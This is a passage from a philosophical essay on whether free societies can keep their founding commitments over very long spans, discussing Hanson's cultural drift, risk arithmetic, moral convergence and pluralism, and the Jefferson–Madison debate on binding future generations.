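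### Who would replace whom?

Hanson's main candidates for replacing modern liberal society are the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). Both groups double about every twenty years. There are roughly 400,000 Amish, so at that rate there would be about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. If nine billion other people had 1.5 children per woman and began to decline at once, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the last, and the Amish would outnumber them after roughly 220 years. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls such projections naive, but he still thinks this one is more likely than any other specific scenario.

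Groups that grow this fast rarely stay the same. A reader of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that some of the Amish might rediscover liberal values, split off and become the majority. If half the people left every twenty years, a group that would otherwise double in that time would stop growing, while the outside world kept gaining members. Hanson replies that people leave because there is a large, rich society to join, and that fewer will leave as that society shrinks. He also accepts that his new majority would eventually grow rich, merge into a single culture and decline too.

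His favourite precedent is the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. But the Christians changed a lot as they grew. Some early Christians were killed for refusing to sacrifice to the emperor's gods. By the end of the fourth century, Christianity was the emperor's own religion and had bishops trained in Greek philosophy and Roman rhetoric. A future Amish majority that had to run hospitals, courts and power stations would probably change at least as much.

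Another objection is that natural selection does not tend to favour what is morally better. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish did replace liberal society, selection would be working as Hanson's theory says it should. Hanson answers that people who value something in their own culture have good reason to stop another from replacing it. That is true, but then calling a norm "adaptive" only predicts that it will last, and people still have to decide whether it should.

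The period Hanson considers healthy also had little moral merit. The peasant cultures of 1700 lived with serfdom, religious persecution and the slave trade, and selection had not removed any of these. The activists he blames for random change include the people who abolished slavery and won votes for women. Judged by the working list of Enlightenment values, the kind of change he distrusts has brought societies closer to their founding commitments.

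One remedy Robin Hanson mentions for low birth rates, though not the one he prefers, is to let businesses raise children for profit and sell them at eighteen. This might well raise the birth rate, but a society that did it would have given up equal rights. His more useful advice, in the Overcoming Bias post *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, is that anyone who wants democracy or open inquiry to last should combine it with norms that help a culture survive. A free society could try to do this by making it easier for people to have the children they want.

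### Does freedom undermine itself?

On Hanson's account, free societies lose their values because too little tests them. Other writers think that freedom itself causes the damage.

Enlightenment thinkers expected critical reason to replace local customs and faiths with a single universal morality. In *Enlightenment's Wake* (1995), the political philosopher John Gray argues that it undermined many of the old beliefs, and then the case for the universal morality as well. He also thinks free markets break up the settled communities that liberal societies depend on. He thinks liberal institutions may survive, but only as the customs of particular peoples, with no special authority over anyone else.

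However, people can keep a practice after losing their best argument for it. The emancipative values that Welzel studied gained support almost everywhere, although philosophers had not agreed on a foundation for them. Gray's argument is more worrying over long periods. "All men are created equal" is a claim about everyone, and a generation that regarded it as a local custom would have less reason to uphold it when doing so became difficult.

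The German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde described a related difficulty in the 1960s. He wrote that the free, secular state lives on conditions it cannot itself guarantee, a claim now known as the Böckenförde dictum. Such a state needs citizens who restrain themselves, tell the truth in court and accept losing an election, but it can't force these habits on them without ceasing to be free. Böckenförde described this as a risk the state takes for the sake of liberty. He wrote partly to persuade his fellow Catholics to support the state, and he didn't conclude that it must fail.

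Karl Popper's *paradox of tolerance*, from a note in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is that if a free society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant may use that freedom to destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. Popper thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote the paradox as a reason to silence extremists. He wanted a free society to claim the right to use force against people who refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments, and respond with violence.

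The usual reply to Böckenförde is that a state can encourage habits without compelling them, especially through schools. In 1976 German educators meeting at Beutelsbach agreed that politics teachers may not overwhelm pupils with the opinions they want them to hold, and must present as controversial whatever is controversial in public life. Pupils taught this way can still reject democracy, so schools make support for it more likely without guaranteeing it.

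West Germany also shows that the necessary habits can grow within a generation. In a 1959 survey, the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba found that only 7 per cent of West Germans named their political institutions as a source of pride. By 1978 the figure was 31 per cent. Prosperity and the passing of an older generation probably explain much of the rise, and no study can cleanly separate their effect from that of the schools. Still, a simple story of decay would have predicted a fall.

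Some democracies defend themselves against the organised enemies Popper described by banning parties that aim to abolish democracy. The German Constitutional Court outlawed a successor to the Nazi Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party, holding that the party's aims were unconstitutional but that it had no realistic chance of achieving them. This ruling is close to Popper's position that bad opinions should be tolerated until they become dangerous. The difficulty with waiting is that a weak party may soon become too popular to ban.

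Bans can also fail. German authorities outlawed the Nazi Party after its attempted coup in 1923, but it was legal again in 1925 and in power eight years later. Turkey's Constitutional Court closed the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, and some of its politicians helped to found the party that won the 2002 election. A government could also use the power to ban parties against honest opponents. And because bans work only against people who organise, they cannot stop citizens from gradually ceasing to care whether elections are fair.

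AI could weaken a limit on how harmful a lasting culture can be, one that has so far held even where laws and schools failed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems come to write, choose and pass on most of a society's stories and arguments, a custom could spread because machines copy it easily, whatever it does to people. The researchers expect limits on political power to weaken in a similar way, because a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less need of its citizens' work or consent. They give little evidence of how strong these effects will be, and people who still own the machines and hold real elections could resist them. But they do identify a way for a free society to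 keep all its institutions while its rulers lose their reasons to respect them. Hanson, in another discussion on Overcoming Bias, expects AI systems to suffer from cultural drift too.

### Small risks over long spans

Even a small risk of losing a commitment becomes serious if it continues for long enough. If the chance of losing it is 0.1 per cent each year, the probability of keeping it for *n* years is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37 per cent after a thousand years and 0.005 per cent after ten thousand.

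The result is very different if the risk declines. When yearly risks are small, the chance of getting through all of them is approximately exp(−*R*), where *R* is their sum. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the sum over all future time is

*R* = 100 × 0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2,

and exp(−0.2) is about 82 per cent. More than half of the danger comes in the first hundred years or so. The table adds two patterns between these extremes.

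| Yearly risk of loss | Kept after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1% for a century, then falls in proportion to age | 72% | 57% | 36% |
| Halves every century, but never goes below 0.001% | 82% | 75% | 0.004% |

In the third pattern, a society ten times as old has a tenth of the yearly risk. It would eventually lose its commitments, but it has a fair chance of keeping them for a million years, so the risk does not have to halve every century. The last pattern is the most troubling because its remaining risk of one in 100,000 a year is far too small to detect in any historical record, yet over a million years the society would almost certainly lose its commitments. For the first thousand years, nobody could tell this pattern apart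 from steady halving.

The risk of losing a commitment may fall as the commitment ages, because more institutions come to depend on it and fewer people can remember an alternative. Among constitutions, however, the risk has fallen only slowly with age.

The same arithmetic underlies the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that a changing civilisation will almost certainly end up in some state it cannot leave. The argument doesn't establish whether that state will be good. Suppose an open society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing its commitments for ever and a 0.01 per cent chance of securing them for ever. It will take about 900 years on average for one or the other to happen, and in ten cases out of eleven the society will lose its commitments. If the yearly chance of securing them were also 0.1 per cent, the two outcomes would be equally likely.

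A civilisation can spend most of its time in a stable state even if it is possible to leave. If the chance of entering the state is one in 10,000 a year and the chance of leaving it is one in a million a year, the civilisation will spend about 99 per cent of its time there in the long run. If the two chances are equal, it will spend half its time there.

Both calculations assume that somebody could know the yearly chances and that people's reactions to danger do not change them. They also assume that a society either has a commitment or has lost it, but commitments often weaken gradually. If each generation passes on 99 per cent of the free speech protection it inherited, only 37 per cent will remain after a hundred generations, with no particular year in which it was lost. People who compare their own rights only with their parents' rights would hardly notice. A written founding commitment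 helps because they can compare their rights with what was originally promised, as Frederick Douglass did when he held his country to the Declaration of Independence.

The most important assumption is that a loss is permanent. France lost and regained its declaration of rights several times. If a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing its commitments and, once they are lost, a 1 per cent chance each year of recovering them, it will hold them about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. A regime with loyal AI soldiers and police might reduce the chance of recovery to zero, making the loss permanent even in a society that had recovered ten times before.

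## Would free moral reflection lead to one future or to many?

A society that never fell under such a regime could argue for a million years about what is good. If good reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, it would hardly matter in the end whether the society started from Norway's constitution or Portugal's, because free inquiry would slowly remove the differences. Everyone might then hold the same values without anyone having imposed them. If reflection leads people to different conclusions, those who share every founding commitment could still disagree forever about family, death or the use of other planets, and the same beginning could lead to many futures.

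### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral realism, the view that some facts about value hold regardless of what anyone thinks, gives the simplest reason to expect convergence. Mathematicians in Kerala found an infinite series for pi more than two centuries before Leibniz found it in Europe. Both could discover it because it was true regardless of who was looking. If moral facts are similar, careful people should keep discovering the same ones, even from different starting points.

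People may also disagree about values less than they seem to. Two people who quarrel over legalising euthanasia may want the same things for the dying and differ only about how the law would affect vulnerable patients. Better information would settle that disagreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument before rejecting it. They expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of separate reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought, and to expose many errors of fact and logic.

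Wealth might help as well. Suppose the satisfaction a woman gets from spending *x* dollars on herself is the natural logarithm of *x*, and each dollar she spends on doing good adds one millionth of a unit. Another dollar spent on herself adds about 1/*x*, which falls to one millionth once she has spent a million dollars, so she gives the rest to good causes. With two million dollars she gives away half, and with a billion she gives away 99.9 per cent. If most people are even slightly altruistic, a civilisation billions of times richer than ours might spend nearly everything on what its people think is good.

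Some agreement already exists. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. A surprising number of readers of the essay's drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and bringing it about.

### Why the agreement might not last

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the outcome the optimists want is unlikely, because most people with power would have to agree on a moral view, be right, and care enough to act on it.

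They think present agreement is a poor guide to whether moral reflection would lead people to the same future, because people mostly agree on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and money. Somebody who thinks only pleasure matters and somebody who thinks people should get what they want can both support a hospital. With enough technology, the first might prefer minds in permanent, featureless bliss, which the second would see little value in because such minds have hardly any wants to satisfy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but almost two miles apart after a hundred miles.

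Some agreement comes from pressure, too. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who judge the past by modern values will also find that history has moved in the right direction. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might see much less progress, since families have shrunk and factory farms now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. It is doubtful that the world's values are even converging, since countries have moved apart in the World Values Survey.

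Moral realism would not be enough either, because the truth might strike most people as alien. People could learn it and not care, just as many who believe they should give more to charity still don't. If believing a moral truth does move people to act, they may avoid learning it. Wealth has not made people very generous so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could give away about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, and that they give about $50 billion. Very rich people can also want more for themselves without limit, such as more years of bliss or more galaxies than a rival.

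If there are no moral facts, reflection is even less likely to lead people to the same views. Two people might both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure, but they would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people should reach the same answers to such questions through reflection.

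One possible reply uses a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start with the same probabilities and know each other's current estimates, they cannot keep disagreeing about how likely something is. So people who want to do whatever is good, and who treat what is good as an unknown fact, should come to agree as they share what they know. But the theorem requires the same starting probabilities, which people from different moral traditions do not have.

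MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a demanding kind of agreement, which extends to the best use of every galaxy. The case against convergence of that kind is convincing, but the case against convergence on founding commitments is much weaker. Utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best could all support free speech and equal legal standing, since each side needs the freedom to make its case. They might stop agreeing on these commitments if one side became strong enough not to need that freedom.

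### Disagreement without error

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people could know all there is to know about values and still live by different ones. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that there are many real goods, that some of them conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. Complete liberty for the powerful endangers the weak, so a society has to give up some liberty or some safety. Someone who lives by Christian humility cannot also have the pride and ambition that Machiavelli admired in the ancient Romans. Berlin called this view *pluralism* and denied that it was relativism, because he thought values were objective and limited in number.

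If Berlin is right, moral realism does not imply one shared future. Everyone could recognise the same 74 goods, and one society could still choose adventure while another chose peace. Reflection would rule out some societies, such as pointlessly cruel ones, and leave many others. A critic can reply that people compare supposedly incomparable goods all the time, for instance when they take a dull job to support their children. Berlin accepted that people make such choices and that some choices are better than others in a particular situation, but he denied that they follow from a single formula that would give everyone the same answer.

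The American philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion without any theory of what values are. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed the *burdens of judgement*, the reasons why sensible, honest people disagree. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and most moral ideas are vague in hard cases. People's whole experience of life affects how they judge. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Rawls concluded that lasting disagreement about religion and the good life is the normal result of free institutions, and that only oppression by the state could keep everyone loyal to one doctrine.

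Superintelligent advisers could remove some of these burdens by sorting out complex evidence and defining vague terms, but they could not show how much weight to give freedom or safety unless that question has a factual answer. Differences in experience might even grow. Two people who have each lived for ten thousand years, one as a farmer and the other as a digital mind with forty copies, would have less in common than any two people alive today. Still, Rawls was describing modern democracies, where citizens have limited time and must make decisions together. He did not try to show that disagreement would survive unlimited reflection.

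In practice, he hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same basic institutions for different reasons. A Catholic may defend toleration because forced faith is worthless, and a sceptic because nobody knows which faith is true. On this view, a civilisation could keep its founding commitments for a very long time even if its members never agreed on why those commitments are right.

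### Which reflection counts?

People who doubt that there are moral facts often say that what is good for you is what you would value after ideal reflection. MacAskill (2025) relies on this idea in *Better Futures* when he writes that his arguments do not need moral realism. He suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct view, others can think of the preferences they would have after "some ideal reflective process".

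The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), asks which process that would be. The idea works well for simple mistakes. A man who loves his puppy would stop worrying about its happiness if he learned that it was an unfeeling robot. But most inner conflicts are not about facts. Suppose a novel contains no false statements and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that it would change her too. Reading it might show her something true about life, or it might only corrupt her, and her approval afterwards wouldn't settle which.

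Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process of reflection. It might be the one that gives a person all the facts, but knowing every fact still leaves open how to weigh simplicity against intuition, or one desire against another. It might be the one the person already trusts, but people are often torn about which process to trust, and some trust processes that would keep them from correcting their present errors. Or it might be the one they would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular. Approving of a process afterwards doesn't show that it was the right one either, since a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing.

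Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can find nothing that determines whether the being understands more than he does or has gone mad. He thinks many processes of reflection might lead to the same conclusions, or at least rule out absurd goals such as eating as many bricks as possible. Otherwise, he thinks, people have to decide for themselves how far to trust their imagined wiser selves.

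In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) raises the related difficulty that this kind of theory produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer about what an actual person should do. He believes its defenders can solve the problem.

A small example shows how two perfectly consistent people could end up with different values. It uses three claims, adapted from one of Carlsmith's cases:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save an expensive suit.
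- It is acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no moral difference between the two situations.

Each claim appeals to many people, but the three claims cannot all be true. Suppose a woman considers them one at a time and accepts each one unless it contradicts what she has already accepted. She will accept the first two and reject the last. If the last claim is the one about the distant child, she concludes that she must give away a great deal. If the last claim is that the situations are alike, she concludes that distance matters. If the last claim is the one about the drowning child, she concludes that she may let the child drown.

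Each claim comes last in two of the six possible orders, so an AI adviser that ran her reflection in every order and took a vote would get a three-way tie. It would plainly be better for her to hear all three claims before judging any of them, but the result would then depend on how strongly she feels about each, and another person who feels differently could be just as consistent. Almost nobody would give up the claim about the drowning child, so reflection would probably narrow the choice to two. A society that adopted the first conclusion would owe strangers far more than one that adopted the second.

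### Was abolition bound to happen?

The abolition of slavery is one serious historical test of whether argument leads people to the same moral views. Almost every large farming society had slavery, and today no state defends it. If people were always going to reject slavery once they thought about it, that supports convergence. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning it could easily have failed to happen. He lists abolition, feminism, liberalism and democracy among the gains that "we could have lost" in Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*.

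He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) points out that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anybody organised against it. Brown thinks the American Revolution made the difference, because it made the British worry about their moral standing and let campaigners present their cause as a way to restore it. Without that crisis, the dislike might have led to nothing. Earlier attempts to restrict slavery had failed. For example, the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but withdrew the ban three years later.

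Other historians see stronger forces at work. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies declined and its manufacturers no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807. Thomas Haskell offered a subtler economic explanation in 1985. He argued that long-distance trade taught people to keep promises and foresee the distant effects of their actions, so they began to feel responsible for suffering far away. If so, any society with large markets might in time have produced abolitionists. Manisha Sinha, in *The Slave's Cause* (2016), treats the resistance of enslaved people as central to abolition. They resisted wherever there was slavery, and in Haiti they overthrew it themselves.

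The evidence favours MacAskill against the view that industry made slavery obsolete. Nazi Germany was an industrial country, and in 1944 it had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them there by force. The many later abolitions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Britain pressed other countries to end the trade and they did not all reach the conclusion independently. Haskell and Sinha are harder to answer, because they describe causes that would have kept operating if the British campaign of the 1780s had failed.

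How far a moral change depends on luck also varies with how long people have to make it. Suppose that in any century there was only a 5 per cent chance of a successful movement against slavery. Its success by 1900 would have been a matter of luck, but the chance of at least one success in ten thousand years would be over 99 per cent. Abolition in the nineteenth century could therefore have been lucky and still have been the likely long-run result of free argument, provided nobody had locked in the values of 1750 first.

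Patel asked MacAskill whether long reflection might be dangerous if modern values are unusually good by luck, since another thousand years of change could bring them back to the average. MacAskill replied that moral change is not purely random because good arguments have some influence, though he called it a weak force. Abolition fits this description, since the arguments against slavery were available for centuries but succeeded only when they had rebels, campaigners and a political crisis behind them. Some future victims will be unable to rebel, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the examples of chickens and of digital minds whose makers design them to enjoy serving.

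### Trading across moral differences

Even if people never agree, they may be able to bargain. *Moral trade* is an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better. For example, someone who cares about recycling might agree to stop littering if someone who cares about litter agrees to start recycling. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral trade the most likely route to a very good future, provided that at least a small minority comes to hold the right values and act on them.

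Suppose two groups divide a hundred star systems, ten near Earth and ninety far away. The first group cares only about the near ones, and the second wants as many as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If they split both kinds equally, each gets half of what it wants. If the first group then trades its forty-five distant systems for the second group's five near ones, the first gets everything it wants and the second gets 90 per cent.

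Trade works less well between people who want the same thing for different purposes. Worshippers of two rival gods may both want every star for temples, and neither gains by swapping one star for another. Each would do better to bargain with an environmentalist, who wants something different. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their property. On moral views that count suffering much more heavily than happiness, a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the good in the future.

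Britain made something like a moral trade in 1833. To end slavery in most of its colonies, Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to work for their former owners for several more years. Opponents of slavery got a result they valued far more than the money, and the owners accepted the deal. But Parliament treated the enslaved people's freedom as something the owners had a right to sell. A society committed to equal rights can let people trade over land, festivals or galaxies, but if it also lets them trade over who counts as a person, those with most to lose may be excluded from the negotiations.

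### Would it matter which future came about?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the futures free people might choose would not all be about equally good, so lasting disagreement could do harm. They imagine a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, at peace, on a restored Earth. Most people would call that close to perfect, but it might still contain one serious moral error that nobody living there noticed. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or they might give digital minds the vote and lose control of society to minds with nothing worthwhile in their lives. They might stay on one planet when many more happy lives were possible, or fill the galaxy when they should have left it alone.

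In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored at random between 0 and 1. The published results are consistent with five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three futures in four have a value below 0.034, and only about one in 1,300 exceeds half the maximum.

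A society that scores 0.9 on four of the factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of 0.07 if the factors are multiplied, and 0.74 if they are averaged. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a society to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That comparison is a good reason to multiply happiness by other factors, but not to treat every moral question the same way. A free and happy society that got the size of its population wrong does not seem to have lost nearly all its value. The scores are also unlikely to be independent, since people who think carefully about one question probably think carefully about others. If all five scores were always equal, the average value would rise from 0.03 to 0.17.

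Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by asking which gambles would be worth taking. If a future is worth less than half as much as the best one, an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than that future for certain. Hardly anybody would risk extinction to improve on the common-sense utopia. They admit that their conclusion is not intuitive but think the alternatives are worse. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. If the value of goods has an upper limit and bads are counted separately, one star system full of misery could spoil an otherwise excellent universe. A reader who finds both results absurd may reasonably trust the intuition about the utopia more than the theories.

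MacAskill puts the value of the future, if humanity survives, at between 5 and 10 per cent of the best it could be. In *Better Futures* he gives an example with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent. Removing every risk to survival would then add 2 percentage points (20 per cent of 10 per cent), while making the future as good as possible would add 72 (80 per cent of 90 per cent). He is less sure that anyone knows how to make the future better in this way, and calls this the strongest argument against his approach.

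### Is survival enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good for the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule *Maxipok*. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the rule makes sense only if nearly all futures are either very good or almost worthless. Convergence would be one reason to believe that, and Bostrom suggested that many civilisations, once they are good enough, might drift towards the best course, much as a planet's gravity captures nearby objects.

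MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide the universe between them and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. They also think that lasting institutions and the first division of space could make these differences permanent, and that some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

Their main example is a world government that would prevent terrorists from killing everyone with engineered germs. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent by making society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet creating the government is still the right choice under Maxipok.

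Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a few cases where it fails do not refute it. It is also much easier for rival governments to agree that nobody should destroy the world than to agree on which values to protect. MacAskill and Assadi would need to show that people who tried to improve the future in subtler ways would usually do better, and their examples do not show this.

Dividing the universe may also help Bostrom's side. If a thousand independent groups each had a 10 per cent chance of using their share well, then in almost every future between 7 and 13 per cent of the universe would be used well. These futures would differ very little in value, so survival would be the main thing left to influence. But people might change the odds before the division. Raising each group's chance from 10 to 11 per cent would add as much expected value as raising the chance of survival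 from 80 to 88 per cent. The groups also would not be independent, since they would all start from the same culture.

*No Easy Eutopia* creates a further difficulty for the argument. Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives. If a single moral error can destroy nine tenths of the future's value, a permanent one is an existential catastrophe by his definition, and Maxipok already requires preventing it. The two rules then differ only over smaller losses, like the 5 per cent in the example.

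Whether that figure is right depends partly on whether free people would reach the same moral conclusions anyway. The world government does its damage by reducing diversity and freedom, and someone who expects such agreement will think that little is lost when people's views become more alike. If the damage came to less than 1 per cent, the world government would be the better choice.

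## Can openness to change itself be made permanent?

Anyone who doubts that free people will all reach the same moral conclusions has a reason to let later generations reach their own. If a society wants generations to keep doing so for a million years, it must at least protect the freedom to change everything else for that long. Kant, Jefferson and Madison each addressed a version of this problem between 1784 and 1790, when people bound the future mainly through oaths, debts and laws.

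### An oath to an unalterable creed

In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant asked whether a church synod could swear an oath to a fixed set of doctrines, so as to supervise its members, and through them the people, for ever. He replied that such a contract would be "absolutely null and void", even if the highest authorities ratified it in the most solemn treaties. He argued that no age may prevent the next from extending and correcting its knowledge, and that later generations may ignore any agreement meant to do so.

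Kant's test for any law is whether a people would have the right to impose it on itself. They could accept a fixed religious order for a short, stated period while they looked for something better, provided that everyone, including the clergy, could publish criticisms of it. But they would have no right to agree, even for a single lifetime, to a permanent order that nobody may question, though a devout or frightened population might well vote for one. Kant applied a similar rule to individuals, who may put off thinking for themselves for a while but may not give it up. By that standard, a digital believer who deletes every religious doubt does something wrong, even if nobody else is affected.

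He based all this on the claim that progress is humanity's "original destiny", which many people would now reject. But the conclusion needs only the weaker premise that any generation may be mistaken about something important. People who accept that premise have a reason to keep the means of finding their mistakes, but the argument will not persuade a synod that is certain of its creed.

Kant also asked for less openness than people often suppose. He held that an officer must obey orders, a taxpayer must pay and a priest must teach the official doctrine in church, although all three may criticise the orders, taxes and doctrine in print. Frederick the Great would make the decisions, and Kant described the king as letting people argue as much as they liked so long as they obeyed. Kant's readers could point out a mistake but had no power to correct it. He might accept rule by wise guardians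 if they let their critics publish.

### Laws that last nineteen years

Jefferson wanted people to have that power. He was the American minister in Paris when he wrote to Madison on 6 September 1789, eight weeks after the fall of the Bastille. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it, and that the dead have no rights over it.

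To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. They could take on debts lasting 34 years at age 21, but only one year at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he then used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. In a steady population with 23,994 births a year, the table implied 348,417 people over the age of 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. Because the population is steady, people who have since come of age would replace them, so after that point most living adults would have had no say in the original decision.

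Jefferson began by imagining that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole rent of France. He asked whether the living French would have to hand their country over to the Genoese, and answered that they would not, because generations relate to each other as independent nations do. He applied the same reasoning to laws, concluding that every constitution and every law expires after nineteen years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

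Jefferson also answered the objection that later generations are free anyway because they can repeal laws they dislike. Repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, the people cannot call themselves together, their representation is unequal, factions capture the assemblies, and bribery and private interests also get in the way. An old law can therefore survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

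Jefferson's calculation depends on people dying. If everyone lived for ten thousand years, half of the adults who made a law would still be alive almost five thousand years later. If nobody died, the law would never expire, and the principle that the earth belongs to the living would favour the founders for ever. A society whose members lived very long lives would need a different reason to set review dates, such as the chance that it had made a mistake.

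Jefferson remained a determined opponent of perpetual laws for the rest of his life. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) quotes him writing in 1810 that to lose the country by strictly obeying written law would be to lose the law itself. In Conner's account, he made an exception only for natural rights, which he thought could never change.

### Madison's replies

Madison answered in February 1790 with *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He divided public acts into constitutions, laws that a legislature has promised not to revoke, and ordinary laws, and raised different objections for each.

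A constitution that expired every nineteen years would lose the respect people give to old institutions, which Madison thought useful even to the most rational government. Each deadline would also create factions that might not otherwise exist. If the people failed to agree in time, the country would have no government at all.

The promises Madison had in mind were mainly debts. He argued that the living may own the earth in its natural state, but the dead drained its marshes and built its roads, and whoever benefits from these improvements owes something in return. A generation may also borrow to fight off an invasion that would have harmed its grandchildren, and nineteen years may not be long enough to repay the loan. Madison's rule was that the debts a generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

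In a video from the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman extends this argument by counting the American Constitution among the improvements that put the living under an obligation. That is a fair reason to treat the document with some respect. But Madison's Constitution also required people to return those who had escaped slavery, so by his own rule the enslaved owed it nothing.

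Madison answered Jefferson's best argument for letting ordinary laws expire by pointing out that the obstruction that makes repeal hard also makes renewal hard. In an assembly where 41 members out of a hundred can block any bill, those 41 can keep an unpopular law in force if repeal is the only way to end it. If every law expires, the same 41 can end a popular one, such as the law against theft or the law that determines who owns which house, or demand major concessions for renewing it. Madison expected property to lose value as each deadline approached, and violent struggles to break out between those who wanted the old rules back and those who wanted new ones.

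He saw no solution except *tacit consent*, the idea that people accept an established law if they don't object to it. Even majority rule depends on this, because nobody alive voted for the rule that a majority may bind a minority. Without tacit consent, everyone who came of age would have to agree to that rule before any vote could bind them.

Madison was right that nobody can start from nothing every nineteen years. But silence is weak evidence of consent where people cannot safely object or cannot imagine an alternative. If silence always counted as consent, an oppressive government could obtain it by frightening its critics. Madison's argument therefore depends on the freedom to criticise that Kant defended. Madison ended by saying that he would be delighted to see Jefferson's principle adopted as a "salutary curb" on unjust or unnecessary burdens, though he did not expect Congress to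 adopt it.

Edmund Burke and Thomas Paine had the same dispute in public. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, and recalled that Parliament in 1689 had submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no Parliament could do this, and that governing from beyond the grave was the most ridiculous of all tyrannies. But in practice he was closer to Madison than to Jefferson, because he did not want laws to expire automatically. He wrote that an old law stays in force because nobody has repealed it, and that this passes for consent.

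### Is a permanent ban on permanence a contradiction?

Jefferson suggested that France should declare in its new constitution that no debt could run for more than nineteen years. By his own principle, the declaration would also have expired after nineteen years, and the next generation could have taken on debts lasting a century. Kant's position has a similar problem, because he says that no doctrine may be placed beyond change but seems to exempt this one.

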